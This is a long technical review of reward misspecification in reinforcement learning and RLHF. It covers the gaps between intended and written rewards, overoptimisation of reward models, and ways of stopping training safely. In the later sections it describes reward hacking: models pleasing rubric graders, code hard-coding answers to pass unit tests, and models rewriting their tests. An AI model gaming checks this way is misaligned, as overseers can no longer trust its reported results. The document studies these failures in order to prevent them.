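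Evan Hubinger related Krakovna and Kumar's levels to the distinction between outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what people want, and *inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective. He placed outer alignment problems between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment problems between the design and revealed specifications. He added that inner alignment is only part of the second gap, because it concerns trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet an objective.

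Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but was less sure about outer alignment. She would count tampering as an outer alignment problem, caused by a flawed implementation of the objective, even though it arises after the design level. Their disagreement doesn't affect the question here, because the ideal-model and model-design gaps both come before the design level, so Hubinger's line doesn't separate them.

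In a later review of the post, Krakovna said she still endorsed the mapping. She had hoped people would propose other ways to match the concepts, and took the lack of response as a sign that connecting such classifications was less valuable than she had thought.

### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of faulty rewards. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they chose a true reward and wrote faulty versions of it, nine faulty versions in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They also varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

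| Kind of fault | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right concerns have the wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the same concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | The proxy covers too small an area or period | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept up their speed and raised the average, while the passengers on the ramp did not move. Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes in behaviour *phase transitions*, and warn that extrapolating from weaker agents will not predict them.

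Capability also depended on training time and precision of control, not just network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with the misweighted proxy, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, more precise control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same.

The three kinds of fault do not correspond directly to the two gaps. Misweighting belongs to the model-design gap whenever the formalism lets the designer change the weights. An ontological or scope fault belongs there only if the state records the right measure over the whole area. In Pan and colleagues' example of a scope fault, a city monitors speeds only on its highways, because covering every road would cost too much, and pushes congestion onto local streets. If the city has to keep its existing sensors, that fault belongs to the ideal-model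 gap.

In the experiments, though, the researchers could compute the true reward. If the formalism allows any reward the simulator can compute, then all nine faults belong to the model-design gap. Five of the nine lowered the true reward, which partly supports the link between design mistakes and extremal effects. The experiments can't test the link between the formalism and regressional effects, because they didn't restrict the formalism.

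Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the COVID task, which is worse than chance. Even a reliable detector of this sort would show only that a policy was behaving strangely, not whether the formalism had allowed a better reward.

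Correlation also gives little warning. Most of the proxies, including several that did harm, correlated strongly and positively with the true reward. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues based a definition of reward hacking on this fact. In their definition, a proxy has correlation r with the true reward over the situations that a reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns.

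Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that is consistent with a given r and optimise for the worst of them. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in five environments. They also prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

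where g is the gain in proxy reward, χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's, and both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 10, the true reward could fall by 0.41. The bound covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits, since the correlation reveals nothing about any others.

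The formula doesn't include the cause of the mismatch, so a designer with r = 0.9 gets the same guarantee whether the correlation falls short of 1 because of the formalism or because of a badly chosen weight. The designer can therefore limit the damage without telling the two gaps apart, but still has to tell them apart to know what to repair.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues made the proxies in their study wrong on purpose. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined rewards that other researchers had tried to get right. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the original researchers.

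"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight checks to reward functions. Four can show that a reward is wrong: unsafe shaping, a preference that conflicts with human consensus, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four are warning signs: missing attributes, redundant attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

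Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. Eight of the ten rewards that the researchers studied closely included shaping, and none of those eight publications separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it was safe.

For the check on preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The estimates leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training.

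The check on risk uses the success rate p at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

In their illustration, the three returns are −5, 10 and −10, so p is 0.25 and the reward would allow three crashes for every successful trip. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as that estimate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-road standards.

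They did not sort the faults by gap, but their descriptions of the ten rewards let us ask which faults a better reward over the same state would have fixed.

| Fault | Would a better reward over the same state cure it? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty for a crash is too small | Yes, because the reward already depends on crashes | Model-design |
| Shaping changes which policy is best | Yes, by removing it or using potential shaping | Model-design |
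| Half the journey counts as half a success | Yes, if the state records arrival | Model-design |
| The reward ignores why the passenger is travelling | No, unless the car has this information | Ideal-model |
| The reward ignores a passenger's fear | Partly, because the car can measure late braking but not fear | Both |

The worst faults are in the first row. One reward gave 0.5 for overtaking and −10 for a collision, so 20 overtakings made up for a crash. Another, as Knox and colleagues describe it, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Apart from the progress lost when the run ended, 0.02 millimetres of driving made up for wrecking the car. Changing a number would fix either reward, without a new sensor or formalism.

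The third row comes from Knox and colleagues' attempt to write a reward for progress. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second car. A reward for arrival would score the second car higher. But the value of being dropped off somewhere other than the destination depends on the passenger's plans. Someone on the way to a drugstore may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car probably lacks that information.

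Calling a small crash penalty a mistake also assumes that the reward is meant to describe good driving. A heavy penalty can teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked, so a light one may get better results from a limited agent. Singh and colleagues got better results from a limited agent in a grid world by penalizing thirst. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true reward separately and raising the crash penalty to its true value as the agent improves.

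### An experiment that would separate the gaps

To measure the two gaps, researchers would need to choose a U* they can compute and then fix the environment, the formalism and the kinds of policy an agent may use. They would search the formalism for the reward whose optimal policy has the highest U*. Let π* be the best policy of all, π_M the policy that this best reward produces, and π_D the policy that the designer's reward produces. The total regret then splits in two:

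U*(π*) − U*(π_D) = [U*(π*) − U*(π_M)] + [U*(π_M) − U*(π_D)]

The first bracket is the ideal-model gap and the second is the model-design gap. For the speeding robot they are 9 and 40. Neither can be negative as long as the designer's reward belongs to the formalism and ties are always broken the same way.

Adding a variable to the state and repeating the search would show how much of the first bracket came from leaving that variable out. Training agents of increasing strength would test Krakovna and Kumar's mapping directly. If they are right, the first bracket should change smoothly as agents get stronger, and any sudden jumps should appear in the second.

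If the reward can be any function of the state and action, the first bracket is zero unless U* requires memory or randomness, so the result is interesting only in those cases or with a more restricted formalism. Training also has to come close to the optimum, or the regret will include the training algorithm's failures.

Searching for the best available reward takes the most computation. A reward with five terms and ten possible weights for each has 100,000 versions, and testing each one requires training an agent.

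Researchers have published parts of this experiment, but it is unclear whether anyone has run all of it at scale. Pan and colleagues fixed the true reward and varied the agent's strength, but they chose their proxies by hand instead of searching for the best one. Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward, but in a small grid world and for an agent with a limited lifetime.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender comes closest to fixing a formalism and trying every reward function in it. They optimised each of the six possible pairs of its four attributes. With a simple sum as the proxy, the remaining regret is 5.9 for every pair. But these proxies always reward more of both attributes. A proxy that peaked when revenue and engagement quality were both 5 would leave enough resources for diversity and well-being to reach 5 as well, for the best possible total of 20. It wouldn't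 reward the system for raising them, so a search that included such proxies would give a regret of zero or more, depending on how the system breaks ties.

### When nobody has written down U*

Outside an experiment, investigators have to infer what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues say the boat in the harbour was meant to finish the race as quickly as possible. They trace the failure to a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, which changed the optimal policy. Potential shaping based on progress round the course would not have changed it, because a boat that returned to its starting point would gain no shaping reward overall. If the designers could have used the boat's position in the reward, the failure belongs to the model-design gap.

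That classification depends on the stated goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher who uses a game only to test learning algorithms may not care whether the agent exploits a loophole. For someone who wanted the highest score, the looping boat was a success and there was no gap to classify. Krakovna and colleagues contrast exploiting loopholes with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its game. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

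Even a clear goal may not settle which gap a failure belongs to. In another of their examples, people judged a simulated robot hand from video, and a learned reward reproduced their judgements. They wanted the hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. If the reward may depend only on that camera's images, and grasping and hovering look identical in them, no reward can score the two differently and the failure belongs to the ideal-model gap. If the reward may also use the positions of the hand and the object, which the simulator has to compute anyway, a better reward was available. Investigators could agree on what the designer wanted and on everything the robot did, and still assign the failure to different gaps because they disagree about which rewards the designer was free to write.

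## What is the best proxy when a language model is trained on human preferences?

A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and writes a *response*. Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers usually learn the reward from people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. We can treat this as a one-step MDP in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

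The formalism is a single score r(x, y) for each prompt x and response y. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

A response that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points more should win 88%. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) compares the resulting scores to the Elo ratings of chess players.

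The formula assumes that each response has one underlying quality and that raters' judgments depart from it only by chance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people violate these assumptions because their preferences can form cycles and because different raters want different things.

### Cycles

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another equals the difference between their scores, so the log-odds for A over B and B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 80% of the time, they still rank the three responses consistently, but no scores fit their choices exactly.

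When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can match even their direction. Suppose somebody asks how to fix a dripping tap, and response A is brief, B is detailed and C is chatty. A third of raters rank them A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Matching these preferences would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

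The Bradley–Terry model fits best when it gives all three the same score and predicts that every comparison is a coin toss. Its average prediction error, measured by the logarithmic loss used in fitting, is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true probabilities. More data cannot reduce the difference. Every rater here has a consistent ranking, and the cycle comes only from adding up their votes, as in the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

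Whether the designer loses anything depends on U*. Suppose each rater values a first choice at 2, a second choice at 1 and a last choice at 0. All three responses are then worth 1 on average, so equal scores are correct as values, even though they predict the votes badly. The designer loses value because the score depends only on the prompt and response, not on who is asking. A language model with information about each user's taste could give everyone their first choice, worth 2, but the score can't reward it for doing so. The corridor robot lost value in the same way when its reward could not depend on sleepers.

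### Votes and averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones badly.

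They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the probability that it wins against a response picked at random from the same pool, counting half a win if it is paired with itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give any response any score, and a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

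If we ignore the penalty, the best fit makes each response's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so the response that wins most often must have the highest score.

This can differ from average utility, for example in a vote among five raters where three rank A above B above C and two rank B above C above A.

| Response | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Average value | Borda count |
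|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B wins more comparisons overall, because everybody prefers it to C. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B about 0.3 points above A. A language model that maximises the score will give B, whose average value is 1.6 lower than A's.

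The result also depends on which responses the developers included. Without C, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Munos and colleagues make the general point that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data, because each response's score is an implicit comparison with the others.

Raters can exploit this. If the three who like A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.43 and A ranks first with 0.57.

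If U* is the average value, a reward model could represent it by outputting 6, 4.4 and 1.6. The loss from choosing B is therefore part of the model-design gap and is not caused by the formalism. Collecting more votes won't close this gap. If the three raters valued A at 5 instead of 10, they would vote exactly as before, but A's average would be only 3 and B would be the best response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings on a common scale would contain the missing information, and a least-squares fit to them would converge on the average.

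Comparisons are enough when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. If each response's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution, and the noise satisfies a mild technical condition, the scores learned from comparisons rank responses by average value. Random mistakes by tired raters might fit this description, but differences between rich and poor students don't, because the grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

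The Borda count may sometimes be a better target than average value. It effectively replaces each rater's values with percentiles before averaging, which limits the influence of extreme preferences. This is harmful when the extreme preference is a poor student's need for money, but it could be useful when a few raters strongly want something dangerous.

### Formalisms that hold more than one score

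Developers have several alternatives to the single score, and each makes something else harder.

| Formalism | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads two responses together | Any pattern of pairwise preferences | About K² evaluations to compare K responses |
| Several numbers for each response | Cycles, with only K evaluations | There may be no best response to aim for |
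| A distribution over scores | How much raters disagree about a response | Developers must choose how to turn the distribution into a reward |
| A mixture of rankings | Groups of raters with different tastes | Votes on pairs may not reveal the groups |
| A rubric | Separate criteria with adjustable weights | Somebody has to choose the criteria and grade each one |

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a response has two numbers, a and b, and its log-odds of beating a response with numbers a′ and b′ are ab′ − ba′. If b is 1 for every response, this becomes a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if a and b are coordinates that place the three answers about the tap at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.894, each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time. Longer lists can reproduce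 any table of log-odds.

On a test set of cyclic preferences, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that scores can express and a part that is purely cyclic. For the three answers about the tap, the part that scores can express is zero.

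Representing a cycle doesn't settle which response the language model should give. Munos and colleagues propose looking for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two policies compete for the rater's vote. For the three answers, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and ties with every rival policy. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose two-thirds of the time to a policy that always gave a particular one of the others.

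The Nash policy is also more stable. Suppose 34% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 33% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 33% rank them C, A, B. A gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, so a language model that maximises the score without restraint will always give A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%. But if users value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, its average value is almost the same as that of always giving A. The Nash policy is better only if the designer cares about winning votes or about variety, and it still gives most users something other than their first choice.

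Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the scores but gave each response a distribution of them, to represent its different values in different hidden contexts. They tested this on human votes in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then checked whether reward models scored safe responses higher than *jailbroken* ones, in which a trick prompt had drawn harmful text out of a chatbot.

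| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of vote | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over ten or more possible scores, both kinds | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

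Using the distributions alone made the results worse. The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its range, which penalises responses that one group of raters would strongly dislike. The tests covered only the reward models' preferences, and no chatbot was trained on them.

These distributions show how much raters disagree, but not which raters agree with each other. To represent that, a developer can assume several groups of raters, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if half the raters rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Anonymous votes on pairs therefore look the same in both populations,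 although half the raters put B first in the second population and nobody does in the first.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the models' preferences can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such cycles come from a mixture of consistent rankings inside one model. Its statistical model also allows for some purely random choices. Because such a complex statistical model may have no unique solution, the researchers first checked their fitting method on artificial data.

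A *rubric* breaks quality into criteria, such as accuracy, tone and safety, and a person or a language model grades each one. If the developer combines the grades into one number, the reward function still gives each prompt and response a single score, which can include a veto for unsafe answers. With a rubric, the developer openly sets the weights of the criteria instead of leaving them to the outcome of a vote.

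Keeping the grades separate also lets the weights change later. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares training a language model on one set of weights with choosing among an untrained model's responses once the weights are known. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on caution, the first is better, by 0.78 to 0.58. Strong training on these weights leaves a model that almost always gives the first response. For a user with the opposite weights, that response is worth 0.42 and the other 0.82. Gans proves that choosing afterwards gives better results whenever a change in the weights could change which response is best and the training is strong enough. But the comparison assumes that the system can search all possible responses, which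 takes a lot of computation if good ones are rare.

A rubric can still omit an important criterion, and a language model can learn to please the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists rubric grading among the settings where models exploit their evaluators' blind spots.

### The gold reward model

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model optimises a learned score too hard. Human preference labels are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy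 and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, so halving β doubles the best achievable score. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

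They used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the two constants. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and they attributed the difference between its slope and α to the regressional effect. They attributed β mostly to the extremal effect, because the gold score could not have fallen if the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise. By their calculation, retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during optimisation would add βd log k to the final gold score but would not reduce the regressional loss.

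The ideal-model gap is zero in this experiment, because the gold model is itself a single score for each prompt and response, which the formalism can express exactly. Krakovna and Kumar's mapping, under which the regressional loss would measure that gap, therefore doesn't hold here. Both losses come from limited data, limited training and small networks, so they belong to the model-design gap. If network size counted as part of the formalism, some of the loss could belong to the ideal-model gap instead, since a network with 3 million parameters can't reproduce everything that one with 6 billion computes. Even then, the experiment couldn't show the effects of cycles or disagreement, because a single gold model has neither. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't capture the difference between labels and what people intend.

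An experiment can reveal the limits of the formalism only if the source of the labels includes something that a single score cannot represent. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small experiment that meets this condition. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a, and the rest are worth 2a if a hidden coin toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Every option is therefore worth a on average, so the best is 1. The fitted scores, however, closely followed the Borda count, which peaks just below 0.8.

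Because U* is known here, we can calculate both gaps. A policy that could see the coin would choose 1 on heads, worth 2, and an option just below 0.8 on tails, for an average of about 1.4. The best policy that any single score can produce earns 1, so the ideal-model gap is about 0.4. The fitted score leads to a policy that earns about 0.8, so the model-design gap is about 0.2. With a gold model, the ideal-model gap would have been zero by construction.

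Larger experiments since 2022 have mostly still used a gold model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship for which the 2022 paper gave no formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It increased M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

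The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% with 500 times as much data. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so that result hardly distinguishes the two. The square root was more clearly the better fit for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

Their theory explains why returns diminish. Suppose the gold scores of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve on the starting model by more than

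σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Beyond a certain K, further optimisation is useless without more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM).

They also tested noisy labels, with about a third of the choices reversed, and found a similar trend. But they generated the noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single score was again the right formalism by construction. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

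### Low error, high regret

A reward model can predict its data well and still lead to a bad policy. In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They measured error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the true reward's range. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees low regret.

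For any fixed error ε, however, the guarantee can fail. Suppose less than ε of the data covers the states and actions that a high-regret policy visits. A learned reward could give those states and actions the maximum value and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

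For a choice among responses to one prompt, the regret is at most ε/m of the range, where ε is the error of the learned reward and m is the probability of the rarest response in the data. If m is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 10% of the range requires an error below one in ten million. A language model can write far more than a million responses, so a guarantee that covers all of them is unachievable in practice. The theorem concerns the worst learned reward consistent with the error, and training may well find a better one.

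Gans gives an example with only three responses. The learned reward is a weighted sum of a true part, the probability q that a response is acceptable, and a spurious part, s:

r = 0.6q + 0.4s

| Response | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

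Under the starting probabilities, r and q have a correlation of 0.88, and the average acceptability is 0.743. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results. As λ falls towards zero, the model ends up giving only response 3, and acceptability drops to 0.4.

Moderate training helps, though. At λ = 0.035 the model has mostly stopped giving response 2 and has barely begun to favour response 3, so acceptability is about 0.86. Acceptability falls below its starting value only when λ is less than about 0.008. Three responses are enough to reproduce the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw with the gold model. The cause is again in the model-design gap, because a single score could equal q.

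### Rewards checked by a program

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program. The program might compare a final answer with the known solution or run *unit tests*, which check that code gives the right output for particular inputs. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

This reward is still one number for each prompt and response, but it doesn't come from votes, so raters can't disagree about it and a response's score doesn't depend on which others the developers sampled. The reward can also reflect facts that a person reading the code might miss, because the program runs the code.

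However, the reward depends only on what the program checks. Suppose a prompt asks for code that sorts a list, and the tests contain three lists. Code that returns stored answers for those three lists passes, just as a real sorting routine does, so any reward based only on these test results must give the two the same score. As with the robot hand that people judged from video, which gap this loss belongs to depends on what the developer could change. Here, it depends on whether they could have added tests with random lists.

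More tests would catch the stored answers, but they wouldn't measure whether the code is easy to read or maintain. Wang and colleagues point out that when only the final answer is checked, a sound derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation can earn the same reward. That may not matter to a designer who only wants a correct number, but it matters to one who wants to learn from the explanation or rely on the same reasoning for a problem without a known answer.

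A language model that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests, which Krakovna and Kumar would class as tampering. A more complete set of tests doesn't prevent this if the model can change them.

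## How can designers narrow the gap or limit its damage?

A designer can change the formalism to bring the model specification closer to the ideal, or keep the formalism and train the agent in a way that limits the damage. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show how much this choice can matter. They trained agents to set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, using a proxy reward that left out the political cost. A reference policy scored −12.3 on the true reward, which includes that cost. Agents trained on the proxy scored −29.6 without a safeguard and −10.2 with the best of six safeguards. An agent trained on the true reward scored −2.7. The best safeguard prevented the harm, but it improved on the reference policy by only about a fifth as much as training on the true reward did.

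### Which change does the formalism need?

A sensible order is to check first whether the reward is missing a variable, then whether it needs memory, and only then whether it needs several objectives or constraints. Adding a variable may require a sensor, but the reward stays a single Markov number and standard algorithms still work. Adding memory multiplies the number of states, and having several objectives may leave the agent without one total to maximise. The designer's judgements of recorded runs can show which change is necessary.

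| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Add a variable | Two runs have identical records from start to finish, but the designer values them differently |
| Add memory | Two steps have the same state and action, but their value depends on earlier steps in the record |
| Add objectives or constraints | The designer prefers a mixture of two policies to either policy alone |

The parcel robot's runs on Monday and Tuesday pass the first test, because the records match and only one run broke the vase. Memory couldn't help, because the robot would remember identical histories. The designer should also check that the judgements are consistent. If someone scores the same video differently on two days, the scorer may be at fault. The variable is worth adding only if knowing it would change a decision.

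Designers can make the reward depend on a variable that only they observe, as in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, but this did not help the corridor robot under stable conditions.

The two junctions pass the second test because the value of the second turn depends on the first. The record contains the first turn, so no new sensor is needed.

The robot that divides its parcels between two offices illustrates the third test. No single reward over the given states can make an even split the only best policy, so a designer who prefers an even split needs either a reward with memory or a constraint. To decide which, the designer can consider a robot that tosses a coin each morning and serves only one office all day. On average, each office receives as much as under an even split. If that is acceptable, the preference concerns averages, and a constraint on each office's average return can express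 it. If not, the designer cares about what happens within each day, and the reward must depend on earlier deliveries.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The objection is weaker when the limit already exists outside the reward, as with a speed limit or a repair budget.

### When to stop optimising

If the designer can't change the formalism, they can limit how far the agent optimises the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule from the geometry of policies. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit vector ρ, the discounted frequency of each action in each state. These points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction,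 the higher its expected return.

If U* is also a reward over the same states, it is another direction, at some angle θ to the proxy. Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always takes the steepest route. It first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises U* as long as θ is below 90°. When it reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. After one or more turns, it may start to lower U*.

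Let ψ be the angle between the current movement and the proxy. The designer can calculate ψ but doesn't know on which side of the proxy U* lies. In the worst case, U* is at an angle of ψ + θ to the movement. U* therefore can't fall while ψ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos ψ ≥ sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos ψ times the length of its vector, so the designer should stop when

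(J(π_next) − J(π)) / ‖ρ_next − ρ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

Here J is the proxy's expected return and ‖R‖ is the proxy's length, not counting any part that affects all policies equally. The theorem gives this rule, but the paper's pseudocode mistakenly reverses the inequality.

For example, suppose a robot earns 4 points for turning left at the first of two junctions and 1 for turning left at the second, but the designer values these turns at 4 and −1. The angle between the two rewards is 28°, so sin θ is 0.47. A robot that tosses a coin at both junctions has a U* of 1.5. Training it in the proxy's direction makes it always turn left at the first junction and turn left 62.5% of the time at the second, which raises U* to 3.375. From there, the only way to raise the proxy is to turn left more often at the second junction. That gains only 0.24 of the proxy's length per unit of distance, which is less than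 sin θ, so under the rule training stops. Continuing would lower U* to 3.

This protection reduces the reward when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If the second left turn were really worth 1, stopping at the same point would lose 0.375.

The researchers tested the rule on grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule it never fell, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Reward is lost because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy would fall, even though most such rewards would still be rising.

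The designer needs an upper limit on the size of the error, θ, but doesn't need to know the error's direction. The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low, whereas setting it too high only wastes reward. The paper suggests estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

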